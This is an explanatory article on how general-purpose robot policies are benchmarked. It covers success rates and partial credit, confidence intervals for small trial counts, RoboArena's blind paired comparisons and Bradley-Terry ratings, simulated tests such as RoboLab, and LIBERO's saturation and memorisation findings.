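# Robot capability benchmarks: what they measure, how fast robots are improving, and how the results bear on safety

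## What a robot benchmark measures

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of physical tasks, with rules for setup and scoring, used to test the programs that control robots. Most of the tasks involve manipulation, such as picking up objects, stacking them, folding cloth, or fitting one part into another. Some benchmarks run on real robots and others in a simulator, a program that computes how objects move and collide. The tests of 2025 and 2026 mainly concern general-purpose robots, which are intended to do many different tasks, rather than factory arms programmed for a single job.

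There is little other public evidence about such robots. Makers publish videos of their machines' best work. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of robot performance in 2026, warns that a task can look solved in a demonstration and still be unreliable in deployment. The website Understanding Robots found almost no independent evaluation of the leading American companies' models. Robocurve, a start-up that builds robot tests, says the same in its Y Combinator profile, though it has a commercial interest in the claim.

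### The block and the bowl

For example, a robot might receive the instruction "put the block in the bowl". A block and a bowl sit on a table, with a camera above them and a robot arm with a gripper beside them.

The *policy* is the model or program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It receives the camera image and the instruction, outputs a small gripper movement, then repeats this with the next image. The *embodiment* is the particular robot body, including its arms, hands, joints and cameras. A score measures the two together, since a policy that controls one arm well may fail on another. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also builds robot models and tests, notes that a laboratory may have thousands of hours of data from one make of arm and almost none from a humanoid.

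A *trial* (also called a rollout or an episode) is one attempt at one task from a fresh starting position. Someone places the block and the bowl, the policy runs until it finishes or time runs out, and someone judges the result. The starting positions vary between trials because a policy that works from only one arrangement isn't much use. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the starting state as a draw from a distribution ρ(s), and the task as a function T that gives 1 to an end state with the block in the bowl and 0 to any other. The goal is to measure *p*, the probability that a trial ends in a 1. The *success rate*, successes divided by trials, is an estimate of *p*.

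Even this simple measure depends on what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, set the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them recorded a failure and the third a success. Written criteria settle such disputes within a laboratory, but different laboratories use different criteria. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a criterion for success, and no two stated the same one. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation.

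A *partial-credit score* also rewards unfinished attempts. Suppose a laboratory gives the block task 25 points each for reaching the block, gripping it, carrying it to the bowl and releasing it inside. A robot that always does the first three steps and then drops the block on the table scores 75 but has a success rate of zero. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw a similar result when they had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Their weakest policy completed the task in 4 of 23 trials, or 17%, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. An engineer deciding what to fix learns more from those completed steps than from the success rate.

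Partial credit can mislead in the other direction, because readers easily mistake it for a success rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led a simulated humanoid benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 71.0. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reported that it had completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Neither number can be calculated from the other, since a mean score of 50 may come from a robot that finishes half its trials or from one that gets halfway every time. Success rates can also hide mistakes. NVIDIA gives the example of a robot that is told to put every plastic bottle in a bin and technically succeeds, even though it also puts in an orange.

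### What may be controlling the arm

Three kinds of controller now compete on these tests. One is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a policy trained to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the motions. The best-known VLA with public weights is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes π0.5's long stay near the top of several rankings partly to tens of thousands of hours of real robot data.

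A *world model* predicts how a scene will change and is often trained on video. Developers control a robot arm by deriving actions from the prediction. For example, the model generates a future in which a block moves to a bowl, along with the arm motions that would move it there.

The newest type of system tested is the *frontier language model*, one of the most capable general AI models, acting through a *harness*, the software between the model and the robot. The harness determines which tools the model has, which commands it may send and how many calls it may make. In the block example, the model looks at a picture and writes a command, such as a target position for the gripper. The harness then moves the arm and returns a new picture. In April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag, and left the movements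 to other software. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the gripper's exact positions itself, though it pauses for seconds at a time while it works out the next one.

The language model's share of the work varies a great deal. In its own robot tests, Anthropic gave models a range of controls. At the lowest level, the models commanded the torque of each motor, and at the highest they steered a ready-made policy that coordinated the joints. In between, they wrote controller code or trained a controller from scratch. A language model's score therefore always measures the model together with a particular harness.

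### Three questions that one score rarely settles

People use benchmarks to find out which of two policies is better, how fast the best policies are improving, or whether a robot is good enough to use, and each question requires a different test.

A laboratory needs a fair comparison and a task of suitable difficulty to find the better of two policies. If both always succeed or always fail, the test cannot separate them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute study with 1,800 real-world trials, therefore used deliberately hard tasks. The team aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences show most clearly. It warned that the absolute rates mean little, because experimenters can raise or lower them by changing the starting positions or the number of demonstrations.

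That freedom does no harm in a comparison, but it makes a trend unreliable. To track improvement over the years, a benchmark must keep its tasks, scoring and conditions the same, and it must be hard enough that the best robots can still raise their scores. Many are not. NVIDIA describes *saturation*, the point at which the best systems all score so high, often above 90%, that a benchmark no longer separates them. After that, scores level off even if robots keep improving. Rising scores can also mislead, because companies often tune their robots to particular tasks, and skill at one task may not carry over even to very similar ones. Understanding Robots gives an example from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where a robot beat the human record for 100 metres. The robots in that race could not stop as a human runner does and ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

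Whether a robot is good enough to use depends on the job. Epoch AI judges this by reliability, speed, cost and *transfer*, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that drops one wooden block in ten might still be useful for tidying toys, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable with wine glasses. A robot that takes 15 minutes to move each block would be too slow for either job. Work close to people requires much stronger evidence, in the form of a long run of trials without a dangerous failure.

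Suppose last year's best policy put a block in a bowl in 40% of trials and this year's does so in 60%. With enough trials, a laboratory can conclude that the new policy is better at this task. It can estimate a rate of progress only if the block, camera and rules stayed the same and developers did not spend the year tuning their policies to that setup. For practical use, the result mainly shows that the robot still fails two times in five.

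### Why the tests are small

Running enough trials is difficult. After each attempt, a person usually has to take the block out of the bowl, put both objects in new positions and return the arm to its start. The same person watches the trial in case the arm hits something, and records the result. Motors also overheat and parts break. A data centre can run a test of 250 written questions for a language model in parallel within a short time, but a laboratory can run only as many robot trials at once as it has robots.

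Pantograph, a robotics start-up, recently compared GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Understanding Robots reports that six robots took a day and a half to complete the 160 trials. Larger comparisons take a lot of human labour. Zhou and colleagues report that the developers of OpenVLA, an early open VLA, needed more than 2,500 trials on four robot set-ups and over 100 hours of human work to compare it with its rivals, not counting the testing they did during development.

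Some of this work can be automated. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to recognise from a camera image whether the task had succeeded and another to put the scene back afterwards. Their system ran about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. But it covered five tabletop tasks, and each new task takes one to three hours of human effort to prepare. Abuelsamen adds that the system can record only success or failure, and that the arms still needed regular pauses to cool.

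Simulation avoids the queue for a physical robot but takes a long time to prepare. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that someone has to model the friction, masses and contacts accurately, which gets harder with every object added. A good score in simulation may also fail to carry over to a physical robot, a difference known as the *sim-to-real gap*.

### What seventy trials can establish

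Because real trials are few, chance strongly affects the results. A policy whose true success rate is 85% will sometimes succeed in 9 of 10 trials and sometimes in 7. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates compatible with the observed results. If experimenters repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

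NVIDIA works through an example with the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes the range directly from the binomial distribution, the mathematics of repeated yes-or-no trials. Let the robot put the block in the bowl in 63 of 70 trials, or 90%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 63 or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. In symbols, with X for the number of successes:

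If a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which the probability of 63 or more successes is 0.025. The upper limit is the success rate at which the probability of 63 or fewer successes is 0.025.

The solutions, 80.5% and 95.9%, are the ends of the interval, so after 70 trials the policy may fail anywhere from one time in five to one time in twenty-five. With 1,030 trials at the same observed rate, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so almost fifteen times as many trials narrow the interval to about a quarter of its width. At Pantograph's pace, running 1,030 trials of one policy would take six robots nearly ten days.

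Suppose a company reports that its policy succeeds in 90% of trials and a rival's in 85%, with 70 trials of each. By the usual approximation, the 95% margin of error on that five-point lead is about eleven points, so the true difference could be anything from a lead of sixteen points to a deficit of six. With 1,030 trials of each policy, the margin falls to just under three points, which is smaller than the lead. An experimenter needs close to 700 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. A five-point lead measured over a few dozen trials is therefore very weak evidence that one policy is better, though the claim may be true.

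Most published experiments are even smaller. In Abuelsamen's survey, 39 papers gave a number of real trials for each task or condition; the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. Nineteen papers that used a real robot didn't report how many trials they ran. Ten trials leave the true success rate very uncertain. In a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses a slightly different formula, 9 successes in 10 trials give a range of 60% to 98%, and 5 successes give a range of 24% to 76%. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true rate may be as low as 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Toyota Research Institute's team saw a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

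Evaluators can get more precise results from the same robots by pooling tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of about 30 points either way for a policy that succeeds in half of its ten trials on one task, but a much smaller margin for the average over all the tasks. However, the average applies only to that collection of tasks and doesn't support claims about any one of them. To compare two policies, evaluators can also give both the same starting positions and look at the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 such matched pairs can usually establish a difference of twenty points if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs.

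A third way to reduce the number of trials is to combine partial credit with a rule for stopping early. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) keep a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a factor between 0 and 1 set from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the measure does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the experimenters may stop and declare the new policy better. On existing data, this took up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. Partial credit helps because it distinguishes a near miss from a frozen arm, while a success rate counts both as failures.

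A confidence interval does not account for changes in test conditions, however narrow it is. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 41% to 85%. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran the policy again from the same starting positions, and it failed all 8 trials. Something in the surroundings that affected the policy had changed without anyone noticing. They therefore advise alternating between the policies being compared within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. If company A tests in March and company B in June, even a thousand trials each will not correct for differences between their test conditions.

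### Early history

Comparing robots across laboratories was difficult long before the current models. In the 2010s researchers tried to standardise the objects that robots handle. The YCB set of 2015, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, gave laboratories the same household objects, tools and toys, with matching digital models. Another approach was to test the robots in one place. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran from 2012 to 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs on a mock disaster site. The South Korean institute KAIST won the final. Human operators supervised the robots by radio and each team had two runs, so the result reflected the operators' skill and a fair amount of luck as well as the robots' abilities.

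From about 2019, much of the effort moved into simulation, with suites such as RLBench and Meta-World that let anyone with a computer run thousands of trials under identical conditions. Real-world tests remained scarce. In HomeRobot, a later competition, robots had to find an object in a home and carry it elsewhere. About 60 teams submitted programs, and the organisers briefly tried three of them in a real apartment. Attempts to copy a physical set-up from one laboratory to another also had poor results. Zhou and colleagues note that policies are so sensitive to lighting and camera angles that using the same robot and objects does not guarantee the same result. Standardised real-world tests were therefore limited to a handful of tasks in a few scenes, too narrow a range for policies meant to work anywhere. *RoboArena* (2025) abandoned identical set-ups and instead ranked policies from side-by-side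 comparisons in many different laboratories.

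## RoboArena: ranking robots tested in different laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each report that their policy puts the block in the bowl in 80% of trials. The first uses a wide bowl under bright, even light and always places the block near the gripper. The second uses a narrow bowl in a dim room, puts the block anywhere on the table, and counts a trial as a failure if the arm nudges the bowl. The second policy is probably better, but a reader who sees only the two percentages would rate them equal. If the second laboratory had reported 65%, the reader would probably have ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

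### What identical conditions cost

The obvious remedy is to make the conditions the same everywhere. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts. FurnitureBench prescribes the robot, workspace, objects and procedure. SceneReplica supplies reference images from which a laboratory can rebuild each scene. This approach is laborious because every laboratory has to match the layout, lighting and camera angles for each new task. Even then, two robots of the same model can differ slightly when new.

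Testing every policy in one place avoids the copying. In the Real Robot Challenge, for example, researchers submitted programs to run on robots that the organisers hosted. But the host has to pay for the robots, the repairs and the staff, and all the tasks come from one site. Contests that bring teams together in person produce results only for the day of the contest.

RB2, a 2021 benchmark, let laboratories keep their own set-ups. It combined each laboratory's ranking of the competitors rather than the raw scores, which were not comparable between laboratories. However, researchers had to retrain every policy for each laboratory and task, so RB2 stayed small. Some general-purpose policies now work in a new room without retraining, which allowed researchers at seven universities and NVIDIA to build RoboArena. They took the idea from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from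 two anonymous chatbots.

### One comparison, step by step

All RoboArena laboratories use the same robot, known as the DROID platform. It consists of a Franka Panda arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the arm, all on a wheeled table of adjustable height. Many universities already had one, and developers can use a large public dataset recorded on DROID robots for training. Almost everything else may vary between laboratories.

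To start a comparison, an evaluator contacts the central server. The server picks two policies at random and returns only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator wheels the robot wherever they like, arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as "put the tape in the drawer". Policy A then runs until it finishes or time runs out. The evaluator puts everything back as exactly as possible and runs policy B with the same instruction. Conditions therefore have to match only between these two runs, which take place minutes apart in the same room.

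Afterwards the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred by their own criteria, and explains why in a few sentences. *RoboArena* reports that the preference did not follow the progress scores in 11% of comparisons, often because the scores were equal. In one such case both policies completed the task, but one moved sluggishly. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the policy that then set it down on the table.

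Developers host their own policies, which receive images from the robot and send back movement commands over the internet. Before a new policy enters the pool, a trained evaluator tries it on a few tasks, ready to intervene if the arm is about to damage something. To encourage volunteers to keep evaluating, the system gives them one credit for each comparison they run. They can use each credit for one comparison of their own policy against another from the pool.

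### The first study

The team began with all seven public policies it knew to work on DROID robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Some were built from π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and others from PaliGemma, a general model for images and text. The policies also differed in how they encode movements. Evaluators at the seven universities carried out 612 comparisons, using hundreds of different instructions.

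To check the resulting ranking, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and scored their progress. This gave 4,284 trials in total (612 comparisons × 7 policies). The team ranked the policies by their average progress across these trials and called this reference ranking the "oracle". The team also used results from a conventional test of the same policies, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy.

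The conventional test had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings computed from the paired comparisons reached 0.97 or 0.98, depending on the formula. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. With equal numbers of trials, the paired method was still more accurate than the fixed tasks.

This check favours RoboArena, though, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as the comparisons, whereas the conventional test was judged on how well it predicted results on tasks it did not include. The study is good evidence that a modest number of blind comparisons can reproduce the result of testing every policy on every task. It is weaker evidence that the order would hold for new tasks, and seven policies are few for a correlation. Two simulated benchmarks provide some support. *MESA* (2026) produced broadly the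 same order, with one disagreement in the middle, and NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between RoboArena's ratings and the results of its own benchmark, RoboLab.

The best policy was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 that represents movements as a sequence of compressed symbols, much as a language model represents text. The weakest used a cruder encoding and often did not move the robot at all. The policies generally handled changes in viewpoint, lighting and background well. They were fairly reliable at picking things up, pushing them and opening or closing simple objects, but did poorly with cloth, tools and multi-step instructions.

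Even the winner had odd failures. It kept moving when told to do absolutely nothing, according to a summary of the evaluators' notes that the team generated with OpenAI's o3 model. The winner also tended to freeze after a first mistake, or to carry an object to the right place and never let go.

### From comparisons to a ranking

RoboArena's calculation starts from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each policy has a strength, which is a positive number. If policy A has strength *a* and policy B has strength *b*, the probability that A wins a comparison is

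P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A policy with three times its rival's strength therefore wins three comparisons in four. It is often easier to work with logarithms. With α = ln a and β = ln b, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *a* gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − α)) = σ(α − β)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference α − β is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so the two policies are equally likely to win when it is zero.

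Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a computer estimates them from the results. If A wins *w* of its *n* comparisons with B, the probability of those results is

[a / (a + b)]ʷ × [b / (a + b)]ⁿ⁻ʷ

The computer multiplies these terms for all pairs of policies and searches for the strengths that maximize the product. Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero shows that, at the maximum, each policy's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins.

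For example, suppose evaluators compare three policies, with 30 comparisons for each pair. These counts are invented.

| Pair | Actual wins | Wins expected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18 to 12 | 20 to 10 |
| B against C | 18 to 12 | 20 to 10 |
| A against C | 26 to 4 | 24 to 6 |

A has 44 wins in total, B has 30 and C has 16. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition. With these strengths, A is expected to win 30 × 4/6 = 20 comparisons against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, for a total of 44. The same calculation gives 30 for B and 16 for C.

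The totals match exactly, but the results for each pair do not, because the model has only one number for each policy. If the odds are two to one for A against B and two to one for B against C, the model must give A odds of four to one against C. This restriction lets the model use indirect evidence. A's 18 to 12 score against B is weak evidence that A is better, but A also beat C much more often than B did, which strengthens the evidence.

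The model also adjusts for the strength of each policy's opponents. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has faced only C and won 16 of 20 comparisons. Its win rate is 80%, while A's is 73%. But D's odds against C are four to one, so the model gives it a strength of 4, the same as A's. Ranking by raw win rate would put D first only because it had never faced a strong opponent.

The Elo rating system, used in chess, applies the same formula but processes the results one at a time. After each game, the winner's rating rises by K × (1 − P), where K is a constant and P is the winner's probability of winning, calculated from the ratings before the game. The loser's rating falls by the same amount. This is convenient when results keep arriving, but the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. In the first RoboArena study, Elo ratings had a correlation of only 0.90 with the reference.

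### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but one RoboArena evaluator may ask the robots to close a drawer and another may ask them to stir a pan. When both policies succeed or both fail, the comparison tells us little about which is better. Which policy is better may also depend on the kind of task.

The RoboArena team therefore extended the model to include each policy's chance of solving the task. If the task has difficulty τ, policy A solves it with probability σ(α − τ) and policy B with probability σ(β − τ). A wins when it succeeds and B fails:

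P(A wins) = σ(α − τ) × [1 − σ(β − τ)]

Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of trials at a moderately difficult task and policy B in 50%. A alone then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of comparisons and B alone in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. On a much easier task, the same strengths might give success rates of 98.8% and 95.2%, so that A alone succeeds in 4.7% of comparisons and B alone in 1.2%. A still has an advantage of four to one, but their results differ in fewer than six comparisons in a hundred.

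As the example suggests, difficulty alone affects how often two policies differ but not which of them tends to win, because τ cancels when one divides A's chance of winning by B's. To let the order change between kinds of task, the team added an offset ψ for each policy on each kind. A policy that is good with cups and bad with sponges would have a positive offset for the one and a negative offset for the other. The full formula averages over the kinds of task:

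P(A wins) = Σ ν × σ(α + ψ(A) − τ) × [1 − σ(β + ψ(B) − τ)]

In this sum, ν is the share of comparisons of a given kind, and each kind has its own ν, τ and offsets.

Nobody has to label the tasks, because the program estimates how likely each comparison is to belong to each kind. It starts with rough guesses, makes these estimates, and then adjusts the strengths, difficulties and offsets to fit the results better. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers barely change. The program also allows for ties.

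With the default setting of 60 kinds and seven policies, the program estimates more than 500 numbers from only 612 comparisons, although a penalty on large offsets keeps most of them near zero. The extension raised the correlation with the reference only from 0.97 to 0.98, so most of the method's accuracy comes from the blind comparisons and the simple formula.

### What a high rank leaves open

Doubling every strength in the Bradley-Terry model leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ranking would look the same whether the policies nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Nguyen and colleagues encountered an extreme case with the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. No policy completed any of the five tasks, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, which was enough to rank the policies. A test with fixed tasks shows more about how often policies succeed. RoboChallenge,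 a shared physical test with 30 everyday tasks, publishes success rates. In January 2026 the leader, a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, completed 50.33% of its attempts, according to Xinhua's report *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

RoboArena's progress scores fill only part of the gap, because the evaluators choose the tasks. If they choose harder ones, the average score falls even if the policies haven't changed. The RoboArena team sees this freedom as an advantage because evaluators can set harder tasks as robots improve. But it also means neither the average score nor the ratings can show how much robots have improved from one year to the next.

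The choice of tasks also affects which policy ranks highest. Most of the tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, so excelling at folding or wiping does little to raise a policy's rank. It is also hard to find out why a policy lost, because camera angle, lighting, objects and instruction all change together from one session to the next. The RoboArena team recommends smaller controlled experiments for such questions.

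The method also depends on evaluators completing their assigned comparisons. The same article on leaderboards reports, as an example of benchmark hacking, that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left comparisons unfinished. Although policies' names are hidden, a team could recognise its own policy by its behaviour and abandon the comparison when the policy was losing, which would keep the defeat out of the data. The article does not establish that anyone did this. RoboArena's organisers responded by marking policies with few completed comparisons. The original study had not tested how well the system resists deliberate cheating.

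RoboArena covers only one robot arm. In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran RoboColosseum, which applied similar blind comparisons to three robot bodies: a cheap small arm, the Franka arm and a pair of arms. Its organisers employed up to 30 full-time operators rather than volunteers, and collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories.

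In a separate part of the study, which also included the G1 humanoid, developers' models trained on 100 demonstrations of each task before the test. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 came first on the small arm, while π0.5 led on the Franka arm and the pair of arms. Agreement between the rankings for different bodies was only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. But each body had its own five tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. The order also changed substantially between these tests and the blind comparisons, which allowed no extra training. A buyer who plans to train a policy for one job therefore cannot assume that the model that leads without extra training will be the best choice.

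RoboColosseum also tested whether choosing the pairs whose order was most uncertain would save trials. With this method, the ranking reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with roughly 1,000 when pairs were chosen at random.

### The leaderboard in 2026

RoboArena has grown considerably since the first study. *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a catalogue entry from Claru, a company that sells robot data, lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials in the public data as of 17 July 2026. The releases include videos and evaluators' comments, so outsiders can check the ratings or recalculate them with another formula.

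In early June 2026, Spirit AI announced that its Spirit v1.6 had taken first place with 1,924 points. The Ukrainian news outlet Channel 24 relayed the claim in *Битва за физический интеллект* ("The battle for physical intelligence") and listed two NVIDIA models behind Spirit v1.6, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 points and DreamZero with 1,763. Spirit AI called this the first time a Chinese model had led the ranking.

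Spirit v1.6's lead over Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was small. If the points follow the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one, Spirit would beat Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in about 56% of comparisons and DreamZero in about 72%. An evaluator would need roughly 500 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that a policy with a 56% win rate is better. Around that time, the leaderboard marked Spirit's entry as based on few comparisons, so the order of the first two places was uncertain. New policies were arriving faster than volunteers could test them.

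A place near the top did not imply reliability either. On RoboLab, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy completed 36.8% of its simulated trials.

### Models that no public ranking covers

Spirit AI led the policies that had entered, but many of the best-known American ones had not. Understanding Robots points out that nearly all the American models on leaderboards of this kind come from organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA, which have academic or commercial reasons to release their models openly. The most prominent exception is Physical Intelligence, which published π0.5 in 2025. Generalist, Dyna and Skild have shown impressive results from their models GEN-1.5, DYNA-2 and S1, respectively, but only in their own videos and blog posts. The same is true of the humanoid makers Figure and 1X.

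None of these companies appears to have explained publicly why it stays out of independent tests. They could enter RoboArena without handing over their models, because a developer can run its policy on its own server. One plausible reason for staying out is that they would have to adapt their policies to a DROID arm, which may be very unlike the robots the policies were trained on. Another is that customers and investors could see a low rank, whereas a company that publishes only videos can choose which attempts to show.

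Because the public rankings leave out unreleased models, the best public policy shows only the minimum that current robots can do. The unreleased models may be much better, slightly better or no better. The rankings also cannot show whether Chinese companies have overtaken American ones, because the strongest Chinese companies enter public contests more often than their American rivals. According to Understanding Robots, the evidence should improve once companies put these robots into homes and other places where outsiders can watch them work.

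## RoboLab: whether simulated tests predict real performance

Simulated tests avoid the manual work of RoboArena's trials, but the sim-to-real gap can make their scores too high or too low. A policy that works well on a real table may fail in the simulator, or vice versa.

### What the simulator calculates

The simulator stores the position, orientation and speed of the block, the bowl and every joint of the arm. When the policy returns a target position for the gripper, a simulated controller turns it into motor forces. A common rule is

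force = K_p × (distance to target) − K_d × (speed)

so the arm pulls harder when it is far from the target and brakes when it moves fast. A physics program then adds up the forces on each object, including gravity and contact, and moves everything forward by a tiny fraction of a second. After several of these steps, a renderer draws what the cameras would see, and the policy chooses its next movement. At the end, the simulator checks the block's stored position, so nobody has to judge whether it is in the bowl.

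Contact is the hardest part of a simulation to get right. A two-fingered gripper can hold a block only if the block's weight is less than 2 × μ × F, where F is the force each finger applies and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and block. A 200-gram block weighs about 2 newtons. If each finger presses with 4 newtons, the gripper can hold 2.4 newtons when μ is 0.3 but only 1.6 newtons when μ is 0.2. An error of 0.1 in μ can therefore make a simulated gripper drop a block that a real one would hold, or the reverse. Developers rarely measure friction for every object. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which presents the Chinese robot maker's simulated benchmark, describes a library of 12,485 rigid objects. The software assigns each object a rough material class, partly from its appearance, and takes the friction from that class.

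Shapes cause errors too, because simulators usually replace detailed surfaces with simpler ones to compute collisions quickly. A simple shape wrapped tightly around a bowl would cover its opening, and a block placed inside would rest on an invisible lid, so developers build the bowl from several pieces. An error of a millimetre hardly matters when a robot puts a block in a bowl, but it can ruin a tight fit. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of plugging a charger into a socket, which current simulators reproduce poorly.

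Soft objects are even harder to simulate. One position and one orientation describe how a wooden block is placed, but a towel can bend anywhere and touch itself. *RoboLab* leaves out cloth, cables and bags, and has few tasks that require precise force.

### LIBERO's high scores

LIBERO, released in 2023, became the most widely used simulated test for VLAs. Developers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. A fifth suite has 90 tasks. Developers typically train a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task and then test it in 50 trials of each.

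LIBERO is saturated, since the best policies now succeed almost every time. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 97.6% across all five suites, 1.1 points above the best earlier policy of its type. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and lists 98.6% as the best published result. Over the usual 2,000 trials, that 0.4-point gap is a difference of eight trials, which chance could easily produce.

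*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. High scores therefore may not show that robots have mastered the tasks.

One LIBERO task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. If the bottle stands in almost the same place in all 50 demonstrations, a policy can learn either to find the bottle or to move the gripper to that place. Both strategies fit the training data equally well and score nearly full marks in the test, so an evaluator has to move the bottle to find out which one the policy learned.

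### Moving the bottle

Zhou, Xu and colleagues did this with three well-known VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. All three had scored above 90% on the original tasks. Once the target was moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's length units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 could still succeed up to about 0.4 units. In other trials the team removed the bottle, and the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm picked up the salad dressing as before.

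*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the policies, in per cent.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
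| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

π0-FAST has the lowest original score of the four but the highest after the camera moves. A buyer who couldn't guarantee the exact camera position would have chosen badly from the original scores.

The tests with altered instructions are stronger evidence that a policy memorised its movements than a fall in success after a camera change, because a policy trained on one view has had no chance to learn another. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate on the object suite barely changed. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in view, success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually went for the soup. The modest losses in the rewording column may therefore mean that the policies already made little use of the instructions.

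The two studies differ on how much a new layout lowers performance, mainly because they define the change differently. The table's last column combines trials in which the target moved with trials in which the evaluators only added other objects, and most policies performed much better in the trials with added objects.

Newer policies do far better on the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* reports a score of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, about two points higher than π0.5. Its policy scores 96.2% when the arm starts in a new position, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten policies tested in 2025. Some of this gain may come from policies relying less on fixed positions. But the seven kinds of change are now public, so developers can also prepare for them specifically, and LIBERO-Plus may become saturated too.

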